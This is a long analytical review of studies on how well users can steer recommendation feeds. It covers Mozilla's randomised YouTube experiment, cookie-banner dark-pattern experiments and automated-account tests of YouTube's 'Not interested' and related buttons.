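The complaint about similar videos may reflect a misunderstanding more than a fault. According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez responded to the research by saying that the platform's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. If the user who is tired of war footage blocks one news channel and then sees the same streets on another, the button may have worked as YouTube designed it. She could still reasonably conclude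 that it was broken, because YouTube gave no explanation on the screen.

To measure what the controls actually did, Mozilla also ran a randomised experiment.

### What people do instead

Many people try to steer the recommender through their behaviour. In 224 responses to Mozilla's survey, people mentioned deliberately avoiding certain videos, and in 184 they mentioned searching for topics to influence recommendations. Others created a new account for certain videos (73) or watched them in a private browsing window (43). The real numbers are probably higher, because people answered in their own words instead of ticking boxes.

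These workarounds kept some respondents from watching videos they wanted to see, because they feared YouTube would then recommend too many similar ones. One interviewee used to log out to watch a Super Bowl commercial and then log back in, so that it would not affect later recommendations.

Interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that some people skip videos even when they can find the "Not interested" button. Of the 34 participants, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 14 had clicked on posts to get more like them. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to a different one when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests.

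Several participants preferred skipping a post to marking it "Not interested" because skipping was quicker or sent a milder signal. One worried that if many people marked a post "Not interested", the post might not reach people who needed it. Another used the button less after finding that it removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones. Usability barriers therefore explain only some of the skipping, and the rest comes from doubts about the button's effect or a wish to send a milder signal.

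Steering recommendations through behaviour is also imprecise. One participant searched for exam centres and began to receive posts about good-luck rituals. She didn't believe in the rituals, but they made her anxious. The app had correctly detected her interest in exams but had no information about which part of the subject she wanted. A control that let her specify that would have helped her more than another search.

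### Controls that satisfy without working

People can also wrongly think that a useless control has helped. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Illusion of Control* with an interview study and an online study of an experimental feed. They found that people were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One that didn't work was a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts in a Twitter feed but actually put them in random order.

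People also tended to blame themselves when the results were not what they expected. Some of Mozilla's respondents did too, saying that unwanted videos had come back because they had accidentally clicked on a sensational headline. If this is common, complaints may understate how often controls fail.

A larger experiment by an overlapping team has since weakened the case for a strong placebo effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults from a representative panel browse a Twitter feed with a working slider, a placebo slider or no slider. The placebo raised satisfaction only slightly, and the effect was just as small in a follow-up with 123 Twitter users.

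Hsu and colleagues also tested why a placebo control might satisfy people. People might enjoy clicking, value having a control available even if they don't use it, enjoy the variety of a random feed, or see an improvement because they expect one. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the last explanation.

A small placebo effect is unlikely to account for all of the 27.6% in Mozilla's survey who noticed a change, which makes it harder to dismiss favourable reports as wishful thinking. But the placebo effect may differ on real platforms, because a popularity slider is very different from a button that rejects a video, and browsing an experimental feed is different from using one for months.

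### Whether people want more control

Some people may leave the controls alone because they're content to let the platform choose. Lukoff and colleagues found evidence of this in design sessions with 13 YouTube users in Seattle. Participants compared versions of the app's home screen that showed unlimited recommendations, three recommendations with a button to show more, or none. They wanted more control than YouTube gave them when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking a recipe, but preferred to let YouTube choose when they only wanted to relax. One said that having to search for everything would give them control but take more time.

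The finding comes from a small group, and "control" here meant control over how people spent their time. The finding is a good reason not to make users choose constantly, but a much weaker reason to make corrections difficult. Our user may be happy for YouTube to pick her evening's videos and still not want footage of bombed streets. A preference set in advance would require no effort while she relaxed, whereas a reactive control requires effort when she least wants to make it.

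A harder problem is that people can't always say what they want changed. When Lukoff and colleagues asked people for three things that made them feel less in control, 55 of the 360 answers had no real content, though some people may have run out of ideas after one or two. Other preferences are clear to the person but don't fit the available buttons. One participant sometimes wanted cat videos, but not a whole screen of them. Another pressed "Not interested" on videos that did interest them, because the videos were tempting but not educational. Even an easily found topic filter would handle neither case well.

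People may also try a non-profiling feed and dislike it. Three of the participants interviewed by Li and colleagues had turned off personalisation on Xiaohongshu because of privacy concerns or to avoid becoming addicted. All three turned it back on because they found the other feed less relevant and engaging. They had already found, understood and used the control, so a usability barrier doesn't explain their return. When few people use a non-profiling feed, the cause could therefore be that the switch is hard to find or that people dislike the feed. To tell which, researchers would have to make the switch easier to reach for some users than for others while keeping the feed the same.

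## Experiments on consent banners and privacy settings

Outside researchers can rarely change how a social media app's settings are designed, but they can redesign cookie consent banners, which ask website visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires consent to be freely given, so researchers have tested how much a banner's design affects what people choose.

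Researchers usually show each participant a randomly chosen version of a banner, with the versions differing in one feature, such as whether the first screen has a "Reject all" button. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in people's choices is probably due to that feature. Experiments are also needed to measure how many people give up at each screen before reaching a button, since inspecting the interface only shows how many screens there are.

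### Position, defaults and wording

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on consent notices with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. When a notice appeared, visitors didn't know it was part of a study, so they probably behaved much as usual.

The first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, varied the notice's position. When the notice was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar along the top. Utz and colleagues suggest that notices low on the screen got more responses because they covered text people were trying to read.

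The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, included a test of defaults. One notice listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, with a box to tick for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239) when the boxes were empty. Many other visitors ignored the notice. Of the roughly 4,000 people who saw each version, about 29% accepted everything with ticked boxes and 0.05% with empty ones.

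Most visitors seem to have submitted whatever was already on the screen, so neither figure is a good guide to what they wanted. When the notice had only "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined, so the near-total refusal with empty boxes is unlikely to reflect a general dislike of cookies. Logs from Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices to about 2,000 websites in the dataset, show a similar pattern, with 98.84% acceptance when the boxes were ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the German site's result was not unusual.

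In the third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, Utz and colleagues changed the notice's text. Slightly more people responded when it mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data", and a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

### Taking refusal off the first screen

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested a more direct obstruction, removing "Reject all" from the first screen of a consent pop-up. They asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each. Removing the option raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the page and by 23 points when it didn't. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the plausible range for the blocking version is 15 to 29 points.

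Participants opened the "more options" link in only 6.9% of the pop-ups. Afterwards, some complained that a pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on its second page. They had much the same problem as YouTube users who have never heard of "Not interested". Most participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues argue that other people would probably cope less well, but they didn't test this.

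A larger field experiment has since confirmed the main result. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 US Chrome users. A browser extension showed them one of six banner designs, chosen at random, when they first visited a website. Participants began with 20 assigned sites and then browsed as they liked for a week. The extension passed their choices on to each website where it could, so those choices had real consequences.

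The plain banner had separate buttons for settings, accepting all cookies and rejecting all cookies, with none emphasised. The table compares it with four of the other designs.

| Change to the plain banner | Choice measured | Assigned sites | Own browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" moved behind the settings button | Refusing all cookies | 24% → 6% | 14% → 5% |
| "Accept all" moved behind the settings button | Accepting all cookies | 65% → 19% | 61% → 18% |
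| "Accept all" moved to the top | Accepting all cookies | 65% → 67% | 61% → 65% |
| "Accept all" moved to the top and the other buttons greyed out | Accepting all cookies | 65% → 69% | 61% → 64% |

Hiding an option on the banner reduced the number of people who chose it by between 67% and 74%. The proportional drop was about the same for acceptance, which most people preferred, as for refusal. Some of the drop in acceptance may be due to surprise, since websites rarely hide the "Accept" button. Order and colour had much smaller effects, and moving "Accept all" to the top made no significant difference on the assigned sites.

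### What one extra screen costs

Farronato and colleagues found that 24% of people who visited the assigned sites and saw the plain banner refused all cookies. Only 6.2% did so when the website moved "Reject all" behind the settings button.

Of the other 178, 83 more people accept everything, 39 more close the banner without choosing, and about 56 more open the settings and accept only some cookies. These are net changes, since nobody saw both versions of a banner at the same moment. Some of those who closed the banner may have thought they were refusing. In a survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance.

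A second extra screen would presumably reduce refusals further. If it reduced them by the same proportion as the first, about 16 of the 1,000 people would still refuse (62 × 62/240). The real number would probably be higher, because people who get past one screen are likely to be more determined than average.

The number of clicks doesn't explain the drop in refusals very well. On the settings page used by Farronato and colleagues, no boxes were pre-ticked, so refusing took only one more click than on the plain banner. In the German experiment by Utz and colleagues, visitors who saw pre-ticked boxes needed five or six more clicks to decline than visitors with a "Decline" button, yet about as many declined. Utz and colleagues concluded that people who want to refuse will make an extra effort.

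The most likely reason for the difference is that the German visitors could see the boxes they had to untick, whereas the American participants had to guess that "Cookie settings" led to a way to refuse. The two studies also differ in country, website and design, so this explanation needs a direct test. If the explanation is right, moving "Not interested" out of YouTube's three-dot menu would help more people than removing a follow-up question.

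### Several dark patterns at once

Real interfaces often combine several dark patterns. A behavioural study published by the European Commission in 2022 found at least one on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. That figure shows how common such designs are, but gives little indication of how strongly any one of them affects a decision.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the combined effect of dark patterns by offering a representative sample of Americans a data protection and identity theft plan that they believed they would have to pay for. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, the first screen recommended acceptance and put refusal behind "Other options". The aggressive condition also made people sit through screens of information before they could refuse.

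In slides presented to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% in the mild dark pattern condition and 42% in the aggressive one. If people who abandoned the experiment are counted as refusals, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. The larger drop implies that about one in eight people left the aggressive version before finishing it. A company that looked only at completed forms would overestimate how well the design worked.

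Each condition combined several tactics, so this experiment can't show which mattered most. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately in a second experiment and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act immediately didn't increase acceptance.

Dark patterns don't always change behaviour, however. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 228 people saw consent requests on invented news websites. The requests varied in whether "Agree" was already selected, whether the design emphasised it, and whether "Manage options" replaced "Do Not Agree". Most participants agreed to every request, whatever the design, which left little room for any design to increase acceptance. In a second experiment, with 255 people, the researchers reversed the designs to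 favour privacy. Preselecting refusal and making it harder to agree both moved people towards refusing.

Participants also felt more in control when the consent request made the privacy-friendly option harder to choose. Perhaps they took "Manage options" as an offer of control, even though it delayed refusal. If so, a feed menu with many settings could reassure people while making the one they need harder to reach, and a satisfaction survey would not detect the problem.

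### Settings that people have to look for

Using a recommendation control is more like opting out of marketing emails or deleting an account than responding to a consent banner. The banner appears automatically, but people have to find the opt-out or deletion page themselves.

Hana Habib and colleagues mapped opt-out and data-deletion choices on 150 websites, then tested whether people could use them. According to a review by Dong and colleagues, the choices were inconsistently labeled and several layers deep, and some participants gave up on sites that did offer the option. Schaffner and colleagues found that the process for deleting a social media account varied sharply in length and clarity between platforms. The experts' click counts for TikTok and Instagram fit that finding.

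These studies compare existing designs that differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of an extra screen as the banner experiments can. Their strength is that they include the search for the control. A platform can hardly claim that deleting an account has to take 13 clicks if a competitor's users can do it in five, although some of the extra steps may prevent accidental deletions.

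People may misreport how they use settings. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper on simpler cookie banners, cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by Bitkom, a German industry association, in which 33% said they customised their cookie choices. It also cites records from a real banner, where only 0.4% opened the detailed settings and 68% ignored or closed the banner. The two groups were different, and someone who customises one banner a month might honestly report doing so, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report having used "Not interested".

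### Which findings carry over to feeds

Hiding an option is probably harmful in recommendation controls too. The harm appeared in several experiments, and Farronato and colleagues found it whether the hidden option was popular or unpopular. But the 70% loss is a poor forecast for feeds, because everyone in a banner experiment faces a choice, while many people who get an unwanted recommendation don't know that a control exists.

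Motivation could reduce the loss but may not prevent it. Someone who closes a cookie banner usually just wants to read the page, whereas our user with the war footage has a reason to look for a remedy. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues put dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming website and told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. Obstruction and preselected options still led people to give up private information. This is the closest of these experiments to a feed control, although the researchers gave participants their goal.

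Defaults probably affect recommendation settings in the same direction as they affect cookie consent. A user who never opens the settings keeps the personalised feed, just as a visitor who presses "Submit" keeps the ticked boxes. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Refusing cookies usually changes little that a visitor can see, but turning off profiling changes the feed at once, and people may dislike the result, as the three Xiaohongshu users who switched personalisation back on did. Many users might also switch away from a non-profiling feed if it were the default, provided the switch was easy to find.

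Unequal effort may matter more for feeds than for consent banners, because people have to make some feed choices repeatedly. Suppose a user opens Facebook five times a day. The profiled feed returns each time, and she remembers to leave it 19 times out of 20. She has about a 17% chance of going a week without forgetting (0.95^35 ≈ 0.17). A banner experiment that counts a single refusal doesn't measure these lapses.

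The evidence on whether repetition wears people down is mixed. As the week went on, participants in the US field experiment more often closed banners without making a choice. But those who saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes made much the same choices as those who saw one at most once every 60 minutes. People may simply have learned that closing the banner was quick.

Farronato and colleagues used a model of people's preferences and the time that choosing takes to estimate how much users would gain from setting their cookie preferences once, in the browser. Compared with the usual US banner, which hides the option to refuse, the gain was about $4.60 per user per week. Clear banners with the same default were worth only about $0.60. The ratio depends heavily on the model, since their May 2026 version puts the benefit of browser-level controls 150% higher than the benefit of banning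 manipulative designs. In both versions, the single setting benefits users more, mostly because it saves time. The equivalent for feeds would be a preference that persists when the user reopens the app and, ideally, applies in other apps too.

The small effects of wording in consent notices are less likely to carry over to feed controls, where clearer labels could help more. Most people already understand "Accept" and "Reject", so rewriting the text around them can't help much. The scope of "Not interested" is unclear, so it is more like the cross that closes a cookie banner, which half of the US participants misunderstood.

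Banner experiments also measure only what people click. An experiment on feeds has to measure both whether people use a control and what they see afterwards, as Mozilla did when it gave YouTube users a one-click button for rejecting recommendations.

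## Mozilla's randomised experiment with YouTube users

Mozilla tested YouTube's controls on real accounts. Volunteers installed Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When they pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. Mozilla published the results in September 2022, in a report by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky that covered 22,722 volunteers.

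The extension submitted feedback for the volunteers, so they did not have to find or understand YouTube's menus. This let Mozilla measure how much the recommender responded to feedback. Mozilla also hid the new button from some volunteers, so it could measure whether people give more feedback when a control is easier to use.

### How Mozilla set up the test

The experiment ran from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. The extension placed each volunteer at random in one of six groups, with an equal chance of each. In four of the groups, pressing "Stop Recommending" sent YouTube a different signal:

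- "Dislike"
- "Not interested"
- "Don't recommend channel"
- a request to remove the video from the watch history

In the control group, the button sent nothing. The remaining group saw no new button and could use only YouTube's own controls.

Mozilla compares the control group to patients who receive a placebo in a medical trial. Volunteers in the control group also rejected videos, but YouTube did not receive their feedback, so their later recommendations show what would have happened without it.

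Volunteers could read in Mozilla's *Privacy notice* that pressing the button might send no feedback and that their data would support campaigns for greater transparency at YouTube. Like the survey respondents, the volunteers were not typical YouTube users, according to a passage from Mozilla's own report quoted in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

The main comparison also involves far fewer people than the headline number of participants. Only 6,147 volunteers rejected at least one video, and together they rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each. If these volunteers were spread evenly, about 1,200 people used the button in each of the five groups that had one.

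### What counted as an unwanted recommendation

Mozilla paired each video a volunteer rejected with every video that YouTube later recommended to that person. If someone rejected a war clip and then received a cat video, a song and another war clip, that made three pairs. The volunteers received about 568 million recommendations during the experiment, and Mozilla had enough information to analyse 163 million pairs.

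Mozilla called a pair of videos a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. It hired 24 graduate students at the University of Exeter to judge this, using a written policy that covered several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject matter or the same political opinions. Of the 44,434 pairs they labelled, they judged 22% bad and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the other 3%.

In one example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a volunteer rejected live webcam footage from Ukraine and later received a video about the removal of dead Russian soldiers. In another, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson discussing Justin Trudeau and then received a Carlson clip about transgender people. Our user wants to avoid recommendations like the first. The second case is less clear, because the volunteer may have objected to Carlson, to Fox News or only to what Carlson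 said about Trudeau.

Mozilla did not ask the volunteers whether they minded the later videos, so it counted a video as a "bad recommendation" if it resembled one they had rejected, whether or not they still objected to it. Mozilla accepts that one rejection need not suppress a whole topic permanently, and that what people go on to watch may justify further recommendations. It argues that people could reasonably expect these controls to work because YouTube offered no other tools for preventing unwanted recommendations.

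Mozilla trained a machine-learning model on the students' judgements to assess the pairs nobody had labelled. The model compares two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, checks whether they come from the same channel, and estimates how likely they are to be similar. Mozilla's *Sharing our machine learning model for YouTube video similarity* reports that the model is about 93% accurate.

The model was accurate enough to estimate how common bad recommendations were overall, but Mozilla found it not quite accurate enough to measure the subtle differences between groups. It misjudged seven pairs in every hundred, which can easily hide a difference of a few percentage points. Mozilla therefore compared the groups using pairs the students had labelled.

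### How much each signal prevented

The bad recommendation rate is the number of bad pairs in a group divided by all the pairs examined in that group. The share of bad recommendations that a signal prevented follows from comparing its group with the control group:

share prevented = 1 − (rate with the signal / rate in the control group)

The rates in the table come from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations* (2022), and the shares prevented come from Mozilla. The 39% is a share of labelled pairs, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants.

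| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

For "Don't recommend channel", the formula gives 1 − 22/39, or about 44%. The published 43% presumably comes from unrounded rates.

These rates are much higher than what people encountered in practice. Across all the control group's pairs, including those that only the model assessed, about 2.3% were bad, so about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a particular video that the person had rejected. If the shares in the table applied to everyday browsing, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce the 23 to about 13, and "Not interested" to about 20.

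Even a low rate can produce many unwanted videos over several months. Boing Boing's *New study reveals what we all know YouTube's recommendation algorithms are terrible* (2022) quotes a figure from MIT Technology Review of about 115 bad recommendations for each rejected video. This fits the baseline rate of 2.3%, since Mozilla analysed an average of about 5,400 pairs for each rejected video, and 2.3% of 5,400 is 124. Rejecting a video did not cause these recommendations, since most would have appeared anyway.

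The figures of 13 and 20 are only illustrative because of how Mozilla chose the pairs for labelling. The students began with random pairs, but for most of the project Mozilla gave them pairs with a wide range of probabilities assigned by its model. Similar videos were therefore much more common among the labelled pairs than in people's feeds. The table must also leave out many labelled pairs, because only 22% of the full set were bad and every group in the table has a rate at least that high. Mozilla's summary describes the pairs in its chart as "high-risk".

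Mozilla acknowledges that the absolute rates are unrepresentative but says the comparisons between groups are valid. The ranking of the signals is probably valid, but the percentages are more doubtful because selecting so many similar pairs can make a signal look weaker than it is.

For example, if the students label all 23 bad recommendations among the control group's 1,000 and 36 of the 977 acceptable ones, 39% of the labelled pairs are bad, as in the table. If "Don't recommend channel" reduces the bad recommendations from 23 to 10 and the students select pairs in the same way, they label the 10 bad ones and again about 36 acceptable ones, so 22% of the labelled pairs are bad. This also matches the table, but a fall from 23 to 10 is a reduction of 57%, not 43%.

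Mozilla's real selection was more complicated, so 57% is not a better estimate. But the example shows that Mozilla could be wrong to claim that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations. The finding that "Not interested" had little effect is more reliable, since the same calculation raises the share it prevents only from 11% to about 16%.

The figure for removing videos from the watch history may also be too low. Volunteers could reject a recommendation without having watched the video, and then there was presumably nothing in their history to remove. Removal may work better for videos that people have watched.

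### Other influences on the result

Liu and colleagues consider the experiment more realistic than tests with simulated users can be, but they also point to influences that Mozilla did not control. Volunteers could reject videos on any topic, so the results don't show how well a button works against a particular topic. They could also keep watching videos like those they had rejected, and use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's.

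Random assignment solves part of this problem. If people who reject war clips and then watch more of them are equally common in every group, their behaviour can't explain why one group received fewer bad recommendations than another.

The use of YouTube's own buttons is a bigger problem, because it can shrink the difference between groups. A volunteer in the control group who saw that "Stop Recommending" had no effect might have turned to YouTube's "Don't recommend channel". This would have lowered the control group's rate and made the four signals seem less effective than they were.

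A few very active users could also have distorted the totals, because people who reject many videos and browse a lot contribute far more pairs than others. Mozilla checked for this by calculating the rate for each rejected video and for each participant before combining the rates, and found no meaningful difference in the results.

Whatever the exact percentages, "Not interested" was much less effective for the volunteers than for the automated accounts run by Liu and colleagues, where using the button repeatedly removed an average of 88% of the recommendations on a topic.

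### Results by channel, page and time

"Don't recommend channel" provides the clearest test of a single button, because measuring its effect doesn't require anyone to judge whether two videos are similar. In the control group, about 0.4% of the recommendations that followed a rejection came from the rejected video's channel, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel".

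Most people would take the label to mean that the channel will disappear altogether. The remaining 0.1% persisted even when Mozilla looked only at the first week after a rejection. Some volunteers may have searched for the channel and watched it again, which would have given YouTube a reason to bring it back, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case. The extension might also have failed to deliver some signals, which would look the same in the data as YouTube ignoring them.

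"Don't recommend channel" was also the most effective control for reducing recommendations of similar videos from other channels. YouTube may treat a click on it as a sign that the user dislikes similar videos too. Or people who see fewer videos from a channel may click on fewer videos of that kind, which gradually leads the recommender to suggest fewer of them. In either case, a user who blocks one source of war footage may see slightly less of it from others.

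Feedback had more effect on the home page than on the sidebar of recommendations beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube relies less on past feedback in the sidebar because it can use the video the person is watching. If our user opens a report about the war, that report may influence the sidebar more than anything she rejected last week.

Mozilla also compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later. The benefit of giving feedback did not change significantly between these periods, but bad recommendations became less common overall over time. This may be because popular subjects change and YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of a person's interest in a topic they seldom watch.

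These averages give little detail about any one person's experience. One volunteer removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history in December 2021. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories and even the removed video itself.

### Whether an easier button increased feedback

In a separate comparison, Mozilla tested whether the effort of using YouTube's controls discourages people from giving feedback. "Stop Recommending" took one click, while rejecting a recommendation through YouTube's controls took at least two. Mozilla counted how often people used any feedback control, including YouTube's own, and divided that count by the number of videos they watched.

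| Volunteers included | With the new button | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 80 per 1,000 videos | About 37 per 1,000 videos |
| Those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer | 50 per 1,000 videos | 23 per 1,000 videos |

The difference among all volunteers was not statistically significant, because rates varied so much from person to person. Someone who watched two videos and rejected four recommendations would have a rate of 2,000 rejections per 1,000 videos, and a few such people can greatly change a group's average. Once Mozilla excluded the people who gave the most feedback, the difference was highly significant. In both comparisons, the button slightly more than doubled the rate.

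Excluding people based on how much feedback they gave could bias the results, since feedback is what the experiment measured. If anything, the exclusion probably made the button look less effective. A button that encourages feedback would lead more people to exceed the limit of 50, so more heavy users would be removed from the groups that had it.

The result is good evidence that YouTube's design reduced the amount of feedback these volunteers gave. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from saving a click, because the new button was also visible without opening a menu and its label, "Stop Recommending", is plainer than "Not interested". The consent-banner experiments suggest that visibility matters more than the number of clicks. These volunteers had also installed an extension about unwanted recommendations, so they may have been unusually keen to try its button.

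More feedback does not necessarily lead to better recommendations, and a person who saw no improvement might eventually stop pressing the button.

Mozilla expected critics to object that a prominent button would get in the way and reduce viewing. It found no statistically significant difference in how much people watched, and participants with the button watched slightly more on average. The result doesn't rule out a small drop, and even a 1% drop would matter to a company of YouTube's size. But it doesn't support the theory that YouTube keeps its controls inconvenient because easier ones would reduce viewing.

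Mozilla concluded that YouTube was "not really that interested" in what its users want and preferred methods that drive engagement. But the experiment measured how the recommender responded to feedback, and a weak response could have many causes. Engineers might give little weight to a button press because it is ambiguous, or because people often go on to watch the kind of video they rejected. Identifying the cause would require evidence from inside the company.

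### YouTube's reply

YouTube said in its defence that its controls do not remove whole topics because this could create echo chambers. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, spokesperson Elena Hernandez also said that viewers could block a video or a channel from future recommendations. 9to5Google quotes YouTube's complaint that Mozilla's report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work".

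The reply is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure. If someone presses "Not interested" on the Ukrainian webcam footage and never sees that video again, the button has worked by Hernandez's account, yet Mozilla would count the next war video as a bad recommendation. Much of what Mozilla recorded as failure may therefore be recommendations that YouTube never intended its controls to block.

It doesn't address Mozilla's result for channels. Hernandez said that viewers could block a channel, but Mozilla found that blocked channels still appeared in about one recommendation in 1,000. This is a failure by YouTube's own standard, though a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

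The reply also makes YouTube's wording harder to defend. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want*, quotes a help page on which YouTube told users at the time that they had several ways to "influence" their recommendations. Even a reduction of 11% fulfils that modest promise. But in its on-screen message, YouTube promised to "tune" recommendations. Tuning implies more than hiding one video, so a user could reasonably expect a broader change.

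The labels mislead people only if the buttons do something other than what people expect, and Mozilla did not measure those expectations directly. Mozilla asked survey respondents what they had done, whether their recommendations had changed and whether they felt in control, but not what they thought each button would do. Their complaints about similar videos from other channels are only indirect evidence of what they expected. A better test would be to show people the buttons, ask them to predict the effects and compare their predictions with what YouTube does.

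For now, the reply supports the charge that the buttons create false expectations (feedforward ambiguity). YouTube knew that the controls would not remove a topic but did not say so on the screens where people used them. The clearer explanations Mozilla asked for would address this even if the recommender stayed the same. The omission could be an oversight, so it isn't evidence that YouTube meant to deceive anyone.

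The argument about echo chambers is stronger for some topics than for others. A person who removed every video from one side of politics might well end up with a narrower view, and Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about controls that work well. It is much harder to see what our user would lose by avoiding footage of bombed streets, or what the volunteer would lose by never again hearing about the grandmother and the cookie dough. YouTube could also greatly reduce a topic without eliminating it, and it already lets people block channels, which can narrow a political feed too.

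### Later research

No one appears to have published a replication with real YouTube users. The closest later work uses automated accounts, sometimes on other platforms, such as TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Tests with automated accounts can show whether a recommender responds to a signal, but not how well the signal works amid people's ordinary viewing.

Outsiders can check only parts of Mozilla's analysis. Mozilla released its similarity models, so other researchers can test them on new pairs of videos. It also released data on the videos that volunteers rejected and those that YouTube recommended. To protect privacy, Mozilla's *RegretsReporter Dataset* includes only information about the videos, the dates and the countries. It does not link the videos to the people who saw them, so researchers can't follow a person's recommendations after a rejection or repeat the comparison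 between the experimental groups.

Repeating the experiment would require new volunteers and, ideally, a random sample of video pairs for people to label. Only about 23 pairs in 1,000 would be bad, so the researchers would have to label many more pairs than Mozilla did to measure small differences precisely. They could also ask the volunteers themselves which later videos were unwelcome. YouTube has changed its controls since 2022, so new results could differ from Mozilla's even if Mozilla's were accurate.

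## Automated-account experiments on YouTube and TikTok

Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject, kept watching others and could also use YouTube's own buttons. Automated test accounts, also called sock puppets, avoid these complications. A script runs each account, so the account always finds the button, presses it on every suitable video and never opens a video just because its headline is tempting. Researchers can then compare accounts that differ only in the control they use.

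Automated-account experiments measure how a recommender responds when someone uses a control persistently and without mistakes, but not how many people would find the control or keep using it.

Liu and colleagues tested YouTube with automated accounts in August 2022, alongside their survey of how many people knew about its buttons. A team at Northeastern University tested TikTok the same way in the spring of 2025. The "Not interested" button usually worked in both experiments.

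### Building up a topic on YouTube and removing it

Each YouTube account first watched 40 videos on one topic, each for up to 30 minutes. It then tried to remove the topic from its recommendations by repeating a single method 40 times. The four topics were the alt-right (a white-nationalist movement), antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the US political left and the US political right. The software chose which videos to watch and reject using lists of channels that earlier researchers had compiled for each topic.

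Liu and colleagues compared seven methods:

- clicking "Not interested" on the first home-page video from a listed channel
- clicking "Don't recommend channel" on such a video
- opening such a video, pressing "Dislike" and leaving without watching it
- pressing "Dislike" on a video the account had already watched
- deleting the latest video from the watch history
- watching videos from politically neutral news outlets
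- refreshing the home page and doing nothing else, as a control

Five accounts used each method on each topic. All 35 accounts for a topic ran at the same time and from the same region, so a change in the news could not favour one method. The five accounts in a group watched different sets of videos, and every group used the same five sets.

The software recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page before the viewing, after it and after the attempted removal. Two of the researchers then classified the recommended channels by topic. Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the home page from 2–11% to 20–37%. The table shows its share after the attempted removal.

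| Method | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike a watched video | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
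| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Refresh only (control) | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so a single video changes it by 2 points. The 88% is the average of four proportional reductions, which range from 64% for the political left to 100% for the alt-right. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only methods that significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics.

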